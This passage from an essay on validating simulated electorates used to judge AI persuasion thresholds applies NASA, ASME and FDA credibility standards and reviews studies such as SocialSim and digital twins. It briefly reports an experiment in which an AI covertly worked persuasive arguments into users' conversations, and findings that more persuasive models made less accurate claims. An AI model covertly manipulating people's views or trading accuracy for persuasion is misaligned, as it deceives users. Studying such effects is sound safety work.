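NASA asks teams to explain where the training data came from, what assumptions they contain, and what choices developers made in building and training the model. Teams should also test the model on data that are independent of the training data. NASA describes the selection and care of data as perhaps the most important part of the evidence, and suggests that teams show, where applicable, that:

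- there were enough training data to fit every parameter with the necessary confidence;
- the data covered abnormal conditions as well as normal ones;
- someone looked for coincidental patterns in the data;
- the data were not "too clean" for a model that will face messy inputs.

A team that rents a language model can show almost none of this. The last point is especially relevant to persuasion. If a provider has trained its model to be polite and reasonable, the simulated voters may be too willing to concede to a good argument and too slow to get angry.

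### What open weights and logs can change

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model. A team that stores a copy can keep using the same version after the developer updates or withdraws the model. The team can also check that its copy is unaltered and that its software reproduces known outputs. But NASA warns that "open" models often come without their training data, which may make them difficult or impossible to evaluate.

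NASA defines input pedigree as a record that follows data from their source to their final form in the model. For a simulated voter, the final form is the prompt. A log of the prompts might show that the program cut off the end of Ana's profile, removing her distrust of new taxes. Researchers can also log the prompts they send to a provider's service, although the provider may add instructions that they cannot see.

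On a fairly generous reading of NASA's levels, these are the highest that a language-model-simulated population could reach:

| Set-up | Verification | Data pedigree | Input pedigree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider's service, no logs** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Provider's service, full logs** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Fixed open weights, full logs** | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Fixed open weights, published training data, full logs** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

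Level 1 verification requires only informal checks with some documentation. Level 2 requires documented checks of every component and of the connections between them, which a language model with fixed weights can arguably meet. Level 3 requires rigorous checks of all the model's capabilities, which is unrealistic for a general-purpose language model. Publishing the training data would raise the data pedigree only to level 1, because nobody has a practical way to estimate the uncertainty in billions of web pages. Rating the inputs at level 3 assumes that the team based every profile on a real survey respondent and did not let a language model invent the details.

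Fixed weights also make it easier to show that a validation experiment is independent of the training data. If the team stores the weights in March and begins a new experiment in April, the results cannot have been in the training data. If the team used a provider's service instead, it would have to trust that the provider had not updated the model in between.

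## Comparing simulated populations with real ones

Verification can establish that a program moves Ana's opinion as its designers intended. Only data on people can show whether a real nurse in Ohio would change her mind. NASA grades that evidence under its validation factor:

| Level | What the model's results must match | Conditions tested | Outputs that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | Measurements on the real system in its operating environment | The whole range in which the real system operates | All |
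| **3** | Measurements on the real system in a representative environment | A significant part of that range | All the important ones |
| **2** | Measurements from a representative system | Points within that range | At least some of the important ones |
| **1** | No data yet, but the team understands the intended use and states it clearly, and the concept, requirements and specifications are correct and address the problem | None | None |
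| **0** | Insufficient evidence | | |

For the simulation of Ana's state, the real system is the state's voters talking to the released AI system and to one another during the campaign. Level 4 would require measurements from such campaigns, covering every condition that could arise. A limited release in the same state might support level 3, and a trial with volunteers in a neighbouring state might support level 2. At levels 2 to 4, a team may use a more detailed model in place of measurements, but that model must have reached the same level.

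NASA also bars any level above 1 until the team has validated the concept. A language model has no written rule for reviewers to question, so a strict reviewer could leave a population simulated with one at level 0, however well its output matched the data. A more lenient reviewer would accept a clear account of what the profiles, prompts and social network represent, and then look at how the output compares with the data.

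The team has to define what counts as a favourable comparison. NASA's minimum is that the uncertainty intervals around the two averages overlap, which is easy to achieve. Suppose a trial measures the AI system's effect as 3 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 4, and the effect on simulated volunteers is 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.5. The intervals overlap, although the simulated volunteers respond half as much as the real ones. Running fewer simulations would widen the second interval and increase the overlap. The simulation would fail if the team instead limited the difference between the averages to, say, half a point.

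### Why believability earns so little

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) found 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact and represent human beings. The published version of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reports that 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, including 15 that relied on nothing else. In some of these studies, researchers, crowd-workers or another language model rated how human the agents seemed. In others, the researchers noted that the agents had formed echo chambers or followed the crowd, as people do. Only 12 of the 35 studies used data from real people as a main test.

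None of the standards gives much credit for believable agents. VV 40's output comparison requires an output measured in a real test. Lifelike dialogue is weak evidence even under the FDA's plausibility category. On NASA's scale, believable agents do not guarantee even level 1, because a program can produce convincing conversation from a mistaken concept of how opinions spread.

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which judges had to decide which of two conversation partners was human. They chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over the real person in 73% of cases. The test did not measure how far GPT-4.5, playing Ana, would change its opinion after an argument about school buildings.

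A language model is an even weaker judge than a crowd-worker, because language models tend to favour their own output. Checking for well-known social patterns is also flawed, because the research that described them is probably in the training data and the agents may be repeating it.

A simulation can also reproduce a real pattern at the wrong strength. *OASIS* (2024), a simulator that can run a million agents, used 116,932 real Reddit comments to test for the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike on a comment influences later readers. Larooij and Törnberg note that the agents showed this effect more strongly than people do. That result would satisfy a reviewer who only wanted to see herding, but a developer who used those agents to estimate how far an AI system's influence spreads between friends could get a figure that is much too high.

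Believability checks take little effort and do catch obvious failures, such as an agent that forgets its own job. About half of the 35 studies also included some objective comparison with the outside world, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models.

### Simulated individuals and the people they copy

People are inconsistent, so a fair test of a simulated individual has to allow for that. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a standard social survey as each person. It matched about 69% of their answers. The participants themselves matched only about 81% of their own answers when they took the survey again two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

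$$\frac{0.69}{0.81} \approx 0.85$$

so the simulated people were about 85% as good at reproducing the answers as the real ones were.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, got a less favorable result. They built a simulated "twin" of each member of a US panel from detailed data on that person, then compared the twins with the people in 19 preregistered studies. The twins were 75% accurate, but their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Simulated people built only from demographic profiles were just as accurate as the twins.

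A simulation can have high accuracy and low correlation. If 75 of 100 voters oppose the ballot proposal, a program that makes every simulated voter oppose it is 75% accurate, but its predictions don't distinguish supporters from opponents. The extra personal data improved the correlation, but the twins performed worse on political questions than on social and personality ones, which is a problem for simulating an electorate.

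People's writing is harder to reproduce than their survey answers. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) held back one real reply from each of 650 users in English, German and Luxembourgish. They gave three small language models up to 29 of the user's earlier exchanges, a short biography, or both, and had the models predict the missing reply. They compared the predictions with the real replies using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording from 0 to 1, and a second score, which measures distance in meaning from 0 (identical) to 2.

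Llama 3.1, one of the three models, had an English BLEU score of 0.053. Training it on the replies of 3,800 other users raised the score to 0.083 but barely reduced the distance in meaning between its replies and the real ones, from 0.420 to 0.397. In Luxembourgish, the same training made the length of the replies more realistic but increased the distance in meaning from 0.579 to 0.605. Where one real user had answered a complaint about a pointless meeting with "Story of my life," the trained model predicted "You should be grateful you have a job."

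Sympathy and a scolding would affect Ana's friends differently, so that difference matters even though a simulated electorate doesn't need to get every word right. These models had only 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The study also casts doubt on the usual practice of simulating someone like Ana from a written profile. Once the models had been trained, adding a biography to a user's history didn't help further. A profile, such as that of a 52-year-old nurse who distrusts new taxes, may be a poor substitute for thirty things a real nurse wrote.

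Simulated people also tend to resemble one another too closely. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies and found that most made some comparison with human data, but fewer than half examined how much the simulated people varied. Most of the studies that examined variation reported less of it than in human populations. Wu and colleagues call this the "average persona". In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 reproduced the popular choices of 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

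A simulation can give the wrong result if its voters' opinions vary too little, even when the average is right. Suppose opinions in Ana's state follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the AI system raises everyone's opinion by 0.02. The share of voters above 0.5 rises from 15.9% to 18.4%, a change of 2.5 percentage points, which exceeds the developer's limit of 2. If the simulated voters have the correct mean and response but a standard deviation of only 0.10, the share above 0.5 rises from 2.3% to 3.6%, a change of 1.3 points, and the system appears to be under the limit.

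The simulation can also overstate the rise in support. With a mean of 0.40, real support would rise by 3.6 points and simulated support by 5.3. An ordinary opinion poll taken before the campaign would expose both errors, because the simulated population would start with far too few supporters.

On a lenient reading, the survey results could put a simulation at level 2 for predicting how groups answer questions. But a threshold for AI influence depends on how much those answers change after people talk to an AI.

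### Persuasion trials as a comparator

Good comparators for the direct effect of AI persuasion already exist. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Personalising the messages had a smaller effect. Where these methods made the AI more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

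A sample of that size can detect small effects. It also gives a simulation more than one average to reproduce. Simulated voters who respond equally to every version of the AI system would not match these data, even if their average response were correct.

The effect lasted longer in some trials than in others, perhaps because the topics differed. About two fifths of the political effect remained after a month. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was undiminished two months later.

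For the developer in Ana's state, if only two fifths of the 0.6-point direct effect in the earlier example lasts until polling day, 0.24 points remain. A simulation that gets the immediate response right but the rate of fading wrong could be off by more than half, so the team needs to validate the two separately.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict experimental effects by simulating people's responses. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants in all. GPT-4 received the text of each experiment and predicted how people with various demographic profiles would respond. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the unpublished experiments, so GPT-4 cannot simply have remembered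 those results.

This is impressive evidence that a language model can rank treatments by their effect, but weaker evidence that it can predict the size of those effects, because correlation ignores scale. If three messages actually move people by 2, 4 and 6 points and the simulation predicts 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is half the true value. A team can still use such predictions to choose experiments, but they could mislead a team that wants to know whether an effect exceeds 2 points. That team should report the average ratio of real to predicted effects beside the correlation.

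These experiments also measured reactions to fixed material, but an AI system in conversation adapts to each objection. A closer test would randomly assign volunteers to talk to the system or to a neutral chatbot, and put a simulated copy of each volunteer through the same procedure. The team would have to finalize its predictions before the volunteers' results came in. In at least some runs, it should also use different language models for the persuader and the simulated volunteers, in case two copies of the same model respond to each other in ways that people do not. If the simulated effect were within the agreed limit, the team could fairly claim level 2 for the direct effect, and perhaps level 3 if the volunteers came from Ana's state and used the system much as they would at home.

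### Forecasting real online populations

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded one of the most serious attempts to test simulations of whole online populations. DARPA's *SocialSim* page gives the programme's full title as "Social Simulation for Evaluating Online Messaging Campaigns". Teams received past data from real platforms and simulated the following weeks. Their output was then scored against what users had actually done.

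*Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher et al., 2019) describes an early round, in which the team simulated GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code in "repositories". They trained their models on activity from August 2017 and the second half of January 2018, then simulated February 2018 with about 3 million agents, which carried out 30 million actions on 6 million repositories.

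They compared six models. The simplest, the "null model", copied the previous two weeks of activity and changed the dates. Others gave each agent fixed habits based on its past activity, or used machine learning to predict which repositories it would work on next. No model was best on every measure, but the fixed-habit agents did best overall, partly because GitHub users change their behaviour slowly. The null model had one of the lowest errors for the number of people contributing to a repository each day, but did badly on the number of problems that users reported in each repository. From the daily contributor results alone, a developer could not claim that simulating 3 million people had improved on copying two weeks of data.

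Blythe and colleagues also found that simulations with tens or hundreds of thousands of agents gave inconsistent and often misleading results, so they built one at full scale. A simulation that represents a state's 4 million voters with 10,000 adults may have the same problem. Its developer should at least repeat some runs with 5,000 and 20,000 simulated adults to see whether the answer changes.

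Later rounds covered political discussion, where habits are less stable. For Twitter and YouTube posts about the 2019 crisis in Venezuela, replaying recent activity predicted the total volume on one platform with an average error of 52%. All five more elaborate methods did worse, and the best of them had an error of 59%. On the other platform, replaying recent activity was the worst method, with an error of 399%, but even the best method had an error of 90%. Events in the streets drove much of the discussion, and past posts contained little information about them.

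Some error measures can favor the wrong model. Suppose the real numbers of posts in four successive hours are 10, 10, 100 and 10. A model that predicts 10 every hour has a total error of 90. A model that predicts the surge but puts it an hour late, at 10, 10, 10 and 100, has a total error of 180. The flat prediction scores better even though it misses the surge, which may be what a regulator fears. SocialSim researchers met this problem when an almost flat forecast scored better than one that varied more on two standard measures of error.

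Researchers have begun to run similar tests on simulators that use language models. *GA-S³* (2025) tested a simulator in which each agent represents a group of users. The test covered 30 online events from 2024, each with seven days of traffic from Twitter, Reddit or Weibo. A version with a single layer of agents had a mean error of 68.78%. An error of that size would put a prediction off by nearly 700 posts if the real number were 1,000.

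A percentage like that should be compared with a baseline. *POSIM* (2026) has a good design for this. It compares its simulator of public opinion on social media with a rule-based model whose agents choose actions at the frequencies seen in past data, and with simpler versions of the simulator that lack its separate steps for updating beliefs and desires. These comparisons can show whether the language model or the added psychological steps improve the forecast.

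Who people talk to also affects how far influence spreads. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) compared simulated and real interactions within and between political coalitions. Within coalitions, simulated interactions matched real ones well. Between coalitions, the median correlation ranged from only 0.17 to 0.4, and changing the language model, the recommendation system or the initial network made little difference. Even at a correlation of 0.4, a linear relationship accounts for only 16% of the variation. In a ballot campaign, conversations across political lines could be the ones that change votes.

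SocialSim compared its simulations with records of the real system in operation, which is the kind of comparator level 4 requires. But the matches were too uneven for a high grade, and posts are not a direct measure of opinions. None of these forecasts tested whether a simulation can predict how an AI system would change a population's support for a proposal. A lenient reviewer could give today's language-model simulations level 1 for that prediction.

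### Accurate people in an inaccurate population

A simulated population can behave differently from the real one even if each simulated person has been validated. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978. In his example, 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needs one other needs two instead, the first person riots alone, because nobody else's condition is met.

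A model that got this one person's threshold wrong by a single step would be right about the other 99 people, yet it would predict 100 rioters where there was one, or the reverse. No survey could measure individual thresholds precisely enough to rule out this error.

A simulation can perform poorly even when it is built on good predictions, as happened in SocialSim. One of Blythe and colleagues' methods predicted which users would interact with which repositories far better than chance. For comments on reported problems, it scored 0.48 on a measure of precision, compared with 0.02 for random guessing. But the simulation the team built on those predictions generally did poorly on measures of the repositories.

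Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, find that researchers often offer evidence about agents as though it supported a claim about the population. They distinguish "generative sufficiency", which means that a simulation can produce the pattern of interest, from a plausible mechanism, which means that there is reason to think the simulation produces the pattern in the way that reality does. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Carl Craver, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers as a person can, but most people do not multiply that way.

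A simulation's mechanism matters when conditions change. A barometer helps to forecast rain because its reading follows the air pressure, but nobody can prevent a storm by moving the needle. Similarly, a simulation might reproduce last year's polls because its language model has learned which groups vote for what, but it could still be useless for predicting what happens when someone releases a new persuader into that population. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model without a plausible mechanism cannot test such interventions. They accept that it may still serve for prediction where people can check its output against what happened.

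To use their four-level scale, modellers define the pattern, then explain which parts of the simulation correspond to which parts of the real mechanism. For the agent-based Ana, a line or two is enough to state that responsiveness stands for how far a person moves towards a message she is willing to consider. Experiments could show that this correspondence is false. When a language model simulates Ana, the correspondence is much harder to state, because the same network of billions of numbers produces her trust, memory and spelling.

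A simulated population can sometimes be accurate even when its individuals are not. Wu and colleagues point to simulated birds that flock convincingly although each follows only three simple rules. Errors in individuals may also cancel out, as when some simulated voters are too stubborn and others too easily led. So accuracy at one level doesn't guarantee accuracy at the other and isn't always required for it, and a team has to collect evidence at the level its claim is about. To support a claim about a state, the team needs data on groups of people who influence one another. For example, it could release the AI system in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then see whether opinion shifts among residents who never used the system.

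Taillandier and colleagues, who reviewed 74 studies, take a stricter position. They support using language-model agents in serious games and, with safeguards, for exploring hypotheses. They call precise quantitative prediction with unconstrained language models "methodologically unsupported" and give election forecasts as an example. Predicting whether support will move by more than 2 points is the same kind of task. They leave open whether the limit is permanent. Language models are improving quickly, so a conclusion about those of 2024 or 2025 may not hold for later ones, but a better model would still need the missing population-level test.

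### The objection that nobody can validate an open system

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, argues that numerical models of natural systems cannot be verified or validated. Such systems are open, so influences the modeller has left out or cannot measure may affect the outcome. Different models can also produce the same result. These arguments give reason to doubt that comparing a simulated population with a real one could settle whether the simulation is valid.

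The core of their argument is that a correct prediction doesn't logically prove a model right. If a model implies that support will rise by 1.1 points, and support does rise by that much, a wrong model could still have given the same figure. Agreement between prediction and observation can therefore confirm a model only partly.

Ana's rule shows how quickly this becomes a practical problem. Suppose researchers see her opinion rise from 0.40 to 0.46 after one message. One modeller judges that the message argued for position 0.60 and sets her responsiveness at 0.3. Another judges that it argued for 0.50 and sets her responsiveness at 0.6. Both models match the observation exactly:

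$$0.40 + 0.3\,(0.60 - 0.40) = 0.46 \qquad\qquad 0.40 + 0.6\,(0.50 - 0.40) = 0.46$$

After a second copy of the same message, the first model puts Ana at 0.502, a vote in favour. The second model puts her at 0.484, and further copies would never take her above 0.5. More data would distinguish these two models, but other models would also fit the new data.

Societies are more open than aquifers. Voters may even react to news of the simulation itself, which groundwater never does.

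An engineer might reasonably object that Oreskes and her colleagues require a model to be true, which no standard does. NASA and ASME ask whether a model is accurate enough for a particular use. By that test, Crater needed only a record of predicting the damage that small pieces of ice do to ceramic tiles. But such a record supports a new prediction only if the new case is like the tested ones, and in an open system that is in doubt.

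The EPA accepted much of the criticism and changed its vocabulary. Its 2009 guidance uses the term model "evaluation" for the process of finding out whether a model and its results are "of a sufficient quality to inform a decision". Part of this process is comparing the model's output with observations, which the EPA prefers to call "corroboration", a term that implies the model is useful, not that it is true. A modeller can corroborate a river model for setting a limit on one pollutant without making any claim about its other uses.

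Replacing "validated" with words such as "corroborated" would achieve little by itself. "Corroborated" is easier to claim, and a developer could apply it after a single loose match. The EPA's approach has some force because the agency also recommends that modellers keep evaluating a model at every stage of its life, so new observations can count against a model that earlier ones supported.

River models are fairly easy to test repeatedly because rivers supply new measurements every season, but a state may vote on a given proposal only once. Developers of social simulations could partly make up for having fewer tests by publishing a forecast before each persuasion trial, limited release and ballot, alongside one from a simple baseline, and keeping the failures on the record. Regulators have no comparable record today, but after thirty such forecasts they would know how often the simulation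 had been wrong by more than 2 points.

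## Using the model beyond the conditions in which it was tested

A developer may want to apply a simulation with a good forecasting record to a case unlike any it has forecast before. To assess its applicability, users of VV 40 look for two gaps. The first is between the test conditions and those of the intended use, as when engineers used Crater to assess the foam strike on *Columbia*. The second is between the output the team validated and the quantity of interest.

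The gap in outputs, between what was tested and what the model is used to predict, is easier to overlook. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a simulated trial of a flow diverter, a device placed in an artery to steer blood away from a brain aneurysm. The researchers calculated how much the device slowed the blood inside the aneurysm in 164 simulated cases, and took a slowdown of more than 35% as a sign that the aneurysm would close. Measurements of blood speed could confirm the calculated slowdown, but only follow-up of real patients could show that 35% is the right cut-off.

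Sometimes nobody can measure the quantity of interest because, as Viceconti and colleagues note, it may lie too deep in the body. A regulator who worries about manipulation has a similar problem, because no survey question directly measures whether people would reject a change in their beliefs if they understood its cause.

### Applicability analysis, with a hip implant as the example

Directly validating a medical prediction may be impossible for ethical, technological or financial reasons. Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models*, found no well-established way to judge how well the available validation evidence applies to such a prediction. They proposed dividing the problem into narrow questions that a team can answer with evidence and expert judgement.

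The team lists all its validation evidence, then compares the outputs and conditions tested with those of the intended use. For each difference, it must give a reason for relying on the model anyway.

Take the hip-implant model from earlier. In the laboratory test, engineers load the synthetic bone and measure strain, or how much the bone deforms. The comparison might look like this:

| Difference | In the laboratory | In patients | Evidence that could help |
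|---|---|---|---|
| **Material** | Synthetic bone | Living bone of varying density | Tests on donated bones, from the least to the most dense |
| **Anatomy** | A few standard shapes | A wide range of shapes | Tests on the most extreme shapes |
| **Load** | Controlled | Walking, climbing stairs, stumbling | Measurements of forces in real hips |
| **Output** | Strain | Bone gained or lost over years | Follow-up scans of patients |

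Engineers have a good reason to use strain as a guide. They know from research outside the model that bone tends to thicken where it carries load and thin where it does not. The developer of a simulated electorate needs an equally good reason to use survey answers as a guide to votes.

A team can also do this analysis before it runs any tests, and then spend its money on the widest gap.

*Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan* applies VV 40's two applicability factors to a model of blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump. The model got the top grade for its outputs because the researchers had validated the flows required for the context of use. For its conditions, it got a C, one grade below the top grade of D, because the tests covered only some points in the intended range. Both grades exceeded the goals for a medium-risk use, but a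 riskier use would have required the top grade on each.

Teams often skip this comparison when they reuse a model. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed models for designing devices that automatically adjust drugs, fluids or ventilation. Several groups had changed the parameters of an existing model of how blood pressure responds to a drug, to represent patients with different sensitivities, but they rarely provided evidence that the altered model still behaved like a patient. A team makes the same mistake if it downloads a published social simulator, gives it new voters and a new persuader, and cites the original validation.

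### Three boundaries around a model

NASA distinguishes three ranges of inputs. In this invented example, the input is the number of conversations that each simulated voter has with the AI system:

| Boundary | Meaning | Conversations per voter |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain of validation** | The results compare favourably with the comparator | 1 to 5, as in trials with volunteers |
| **Domain of verification** | The program solves the problem correctly and precisely enough | Up to 100, as in the team's software tests |
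| **Limits of the model** | The program still produces results | Up to 400, after which a voter's history no longer fits in the prompt |

If simulated voters talk to the system once a day for eight weeks, each has 56 conversations. The program will produce an answer without an error message, but nobody has compared the simulated voters with real people who had more than five conversations. NASA allows this use if the results carry the warning described earlier. In this case, the warning would be that the number of conversations is about 11 times the tested maximum and that the effect on accuracy is unknown.

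The domain of validation can also look larger than it is. NASA defines it as the region that encloses the successful tests, so it may contain combinations that nobody tried. Adding conditions makes it harder to cover. If tests span 80% of the range of each of ten independent conditions, such as age, topic and length of conversation, the share of all combinations inside the region is only

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

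Each output may also have its own domain. After one conversation, a simulation might match both people's opinions and what they tell their friends, but after five it might match only their opinions.

NASA uses these boundaries to grade a proposed use:

| Level | Where the proposed use lies | Compared with earlier uses |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | Within the domain of validation | Nearly identical |
| **3** | Within the domain of verification | Minor differences |
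| **2** | Within the limits of the model | Moderate differences |
| **1** | The model's type, field and purpose match the use, its assumptions are acceptable, and it can produce the outputs | Substantial differences, or no earlier use |
| **0** | Insufficient evidence | |

A use must meet both conditions to earn a level. A developer's first use of a simulation to approve a release therefore earns level 1 at most, however good the validation. This limit is strict but sensible, because nobody yet knows how well the simulation serves that kind of decision.

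Level 3 is too lenient for AI influence because it does not require the use to lie within the domain of validation. A developer could run the simulation with 56 conversations per voter in three campaigns and claim level 3 for the fourth, without ever comparing the results with data from people who had that many conversations. In engineering, earlier uses provide some protection because people notice when a part breaks. They may not notice a wrong estimate of persuasion, so a regulator who borrows this scale should require validation at level 3 as well.

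### From a short trial to years of mass use

A typical persuasion trial differs from mass use of an AI system in at least five ways. Data could narrow every one of these gaps, though some only slightly:

| Gap | Study that could narrow it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Withhold the system from a random group for a year and survey both groups | Effects that take longer than a year |
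| **Repeated exposure** | Randomly assign people to 1, 5 or 25 persuasive conversations | The effect of hundreds of conversations |
| **Spread between people** | Vary the share of users between towns and survey people who never use the system | Spread across a whole country, including through national media |
| **Competing messages** | Test the system with and without an opposing campaign | How opponents adapt once they see what works |
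| **Stronger AI systems** | Repeat the same trial with each new generation | Systems that nobody has built |

Effects measured in a short test may not carry over to longer use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI covertly worked arguments against participants' views on universal basic income into their conversations. Among people who received the persuasion because of the group they were in, attitudes moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in a single-shot test. If a developer had validated a simulation on the single-shot test and assumed that eight weeks of ordinary use would have at least as large an effect, they would have overestimated the effect about fivefold.

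The experiment provides much less evidence about repeated exposure, such as a companion chatbot raising the same subject every evening. The researchers estimated how often each person's usual conversations would give the AI an opening to raise the topic. Even the third of participants with the most openings averaged only 1.87 persuasive conversations over the eight weeks, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78.

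Ana's rule shows why the number of conversations matters. She starts at 0.40 and receives the message at position 0.60 once a day. If none of the shift fades, she passes 0.5 on the second day and approaches 0.60. If half of her total shift fades every night, she levels off at about 0.492 and never votes yes. Both versions put her at 0.46 after the first message, so researchers can't tell them apart from a trial that ends there, but they could by asking her again the next morning.

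Spread is hard to study in a small trial because so few of the participants' friends take part. A person with 100 acquaintances knows 0.1 users on average if one resident in 1,000 uses the system, and 20 if one in five does. Researchers could extend the town-by-town release suggested earlier by giving access to 1%, 10% and 40% of adults in different groups of towns, to see whether opinion among non-users changes with the share of adults with access.

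To test the effect of competing messages, researchers could divide people into four groups exposed to the AI system, an opposing campaign, both or neither. If the system raises support by 3 percentage points on its own but by only 1 point when the campaign is present, a simulation that predicts 3 points in both cases has failed the test.

In a year-long trial, people without access to one company's system can use a competitor's, so the difference between the groups will understate the effect of AI as a whole. It could still be a fair estimate of the effect of adding one more system.

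### Thresholds for systems that do not exist yet

These studies may be able to support a threshold for future AI systems, because the domain of validation covers a range of inputs and a new system can fall within it. If trials have covered systems that raise support among users by between 1 and 5 points, and next year's system scores 4 in the same trial, that system is within the tested range on that input. A threshold of 4 points would also be inside the range, but a threshold of 12 would be outside it.

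The sceptic can reply that a single score leaves out how a system persuades people. Next year's system might reach 4 points by building a friendship over several months, whereas today's systems do it with a list of facts. Users might then be more loyal to it, or more likely to bring their friends. The developer would have to treat the method of persuasion as another condition and check whether the trials covered it.

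The ethical limits on testing support the sceptic's conclusion better than any argument about the future does. Engineers can load an aircraft wing until it breaks, but researchers may not make an AI system more persuasive until it damages a society. If the threshold marks the start of severe harm, ethical trials have to stop below it. Researchers will then have to extrapolate from the strongest tested system to the threshold, however many generations of AI systems they test.

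A regulator could avoid part of this problem by requiring action at the edge of the tested range. If trials stop at 5 points, a system that reaches 5 would trigger safeguards and further study, even if no one knows where severe harm begins. The regulator could set the trigger lower still to allow for unknown error. This would delay some harmless systems, and developers might object that the limit reflects the regulator's ignorance more than any danger. But they could get the limit raised by paying for independent trials that produce the missing evidence.

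### When nobody can test the whole system

Engineers and medical modellers often have to predict the behaviour of a system they cannot test as a whole. One method is to validate the parts first. Pathmanathan and Gray (2018), in *Validation and Trustworthiness of Multiscale Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology*, show how this works for the heart. Modellers start with the channels that let charged particles in and out of a cell. They combine these into a model of the cell, then join many cells with equations for the spread of electrical waves through tissue. They can gather evidence for each level separately.

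The context of use determines how closely each part of a model, as well as the whole, has to match observations. A model of forgetting that is accurate enough for a study of advertising may be too crude for one of a close referendum.

For an election, the parts could be the effect of one conversation, how quickly that effect fades, how much users pass on to others, and how opinions turn into votes. Researchers can study each of these in people. In an agent-based model, the team can also test each rule separately. In a language-model-simulated population, the same network produces all the voters' reactions, so retraining it to make the voters forget more realistically might also change how they argue.

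Small errors in the parts can add up. If the prediction is the product of four parts and each is 10% too high, the result is too high by a factor of

$$1.1^4 \approx 1.46$$

A predicted change of 1.1 points would then correspond to a true change of about 0.75. Joining the parts is the bigger difficulty. Heart modellers have well-studied equations for how current passes between cells, but there are no equivalent equations for how people influence one another, and Granovetter's example of rioters shows how much can depend on that influence. Validating the parts can rule out many errors in a simulated society, but it cannot replace a test on groups of people.

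NASA accepts data from similar systems as a comparator, and these data carry over better. The closest match for a new AI system is probably an earlier version used in the same country. Past campaigns by human canvassers are a more distant match, partly because canvassers differ from one another and some of their individual biases cancel out, whereas a single AI system could push millions of people in the same direction with the same argument.

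The people in the tests also have to resemble the people the model is intended to simulate. *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling* suggests that teams could grade this separately, as the "representativeness of validation subjects". People paid to answer online surveys may be a poor guide to voters who avoid surveys and distrust AI.

The most formal method is for predicting quantities that nobody has observed. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) restricts it to models that embed less reliable components in highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy. Modellers add a mathematical description of the error to the less reliable components, then use the whole model to calculate how uncertain the unobserved quantity is. They can trust the result because the theory connecting that quantity to their observations is not in doubt.

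Social simulations have no such core. Developers can adopt the practice of describing the error in each part, but the only undisputed rules about voters are rules of counting. Those rules can still set a useful limit. If 20% of voters use the AI system, at most one user in 20 changes sides because of it, and users influence nobody else, then at most 1% of voters change sides. That limit no longer holds once users influence others. For a threshold based on votes, the spread of influence between people may therefore be the best gap to study first. If trials showed very little spread, the developer could estimate most of the effect with simple arithmetic and would hardly need the simulation.

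## Uncertainty, sensitivity and safety margins

Anyone who compares an estimate of AI influence with a limit needs to know how far off the estimate could be, whether it comes from simple arithmetic or a simulation of 10,000 voters.

NASA requires analysts who report results to decision-makers to address the uncertainty in one of three ways. They can give it in numbers, such as "1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.8". They can describe it in words such as "small" and justify the description, perhaps by comparison with a similar problem. Or they can state that they have no estimate. In the first two cases, they must also explain how they arrived at the numbers or description. A team can therefore comply without estimating the uncertainty, but saying so should stop readers from treating a result of 1.1 points as exact.

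The report must also include warnings about broken assumptions, unmet acceptance criteria, known defects and error messages, with at least a rough idea of how each affects the results. NASA further recommends recording anything significant that the uncertainty analysis left out. For a simulated electorate, such an omission might be an opposing campaign.

VV 40 deals with much of this under its factor for model inputs, but NASA grades it in more detail, under two factors:

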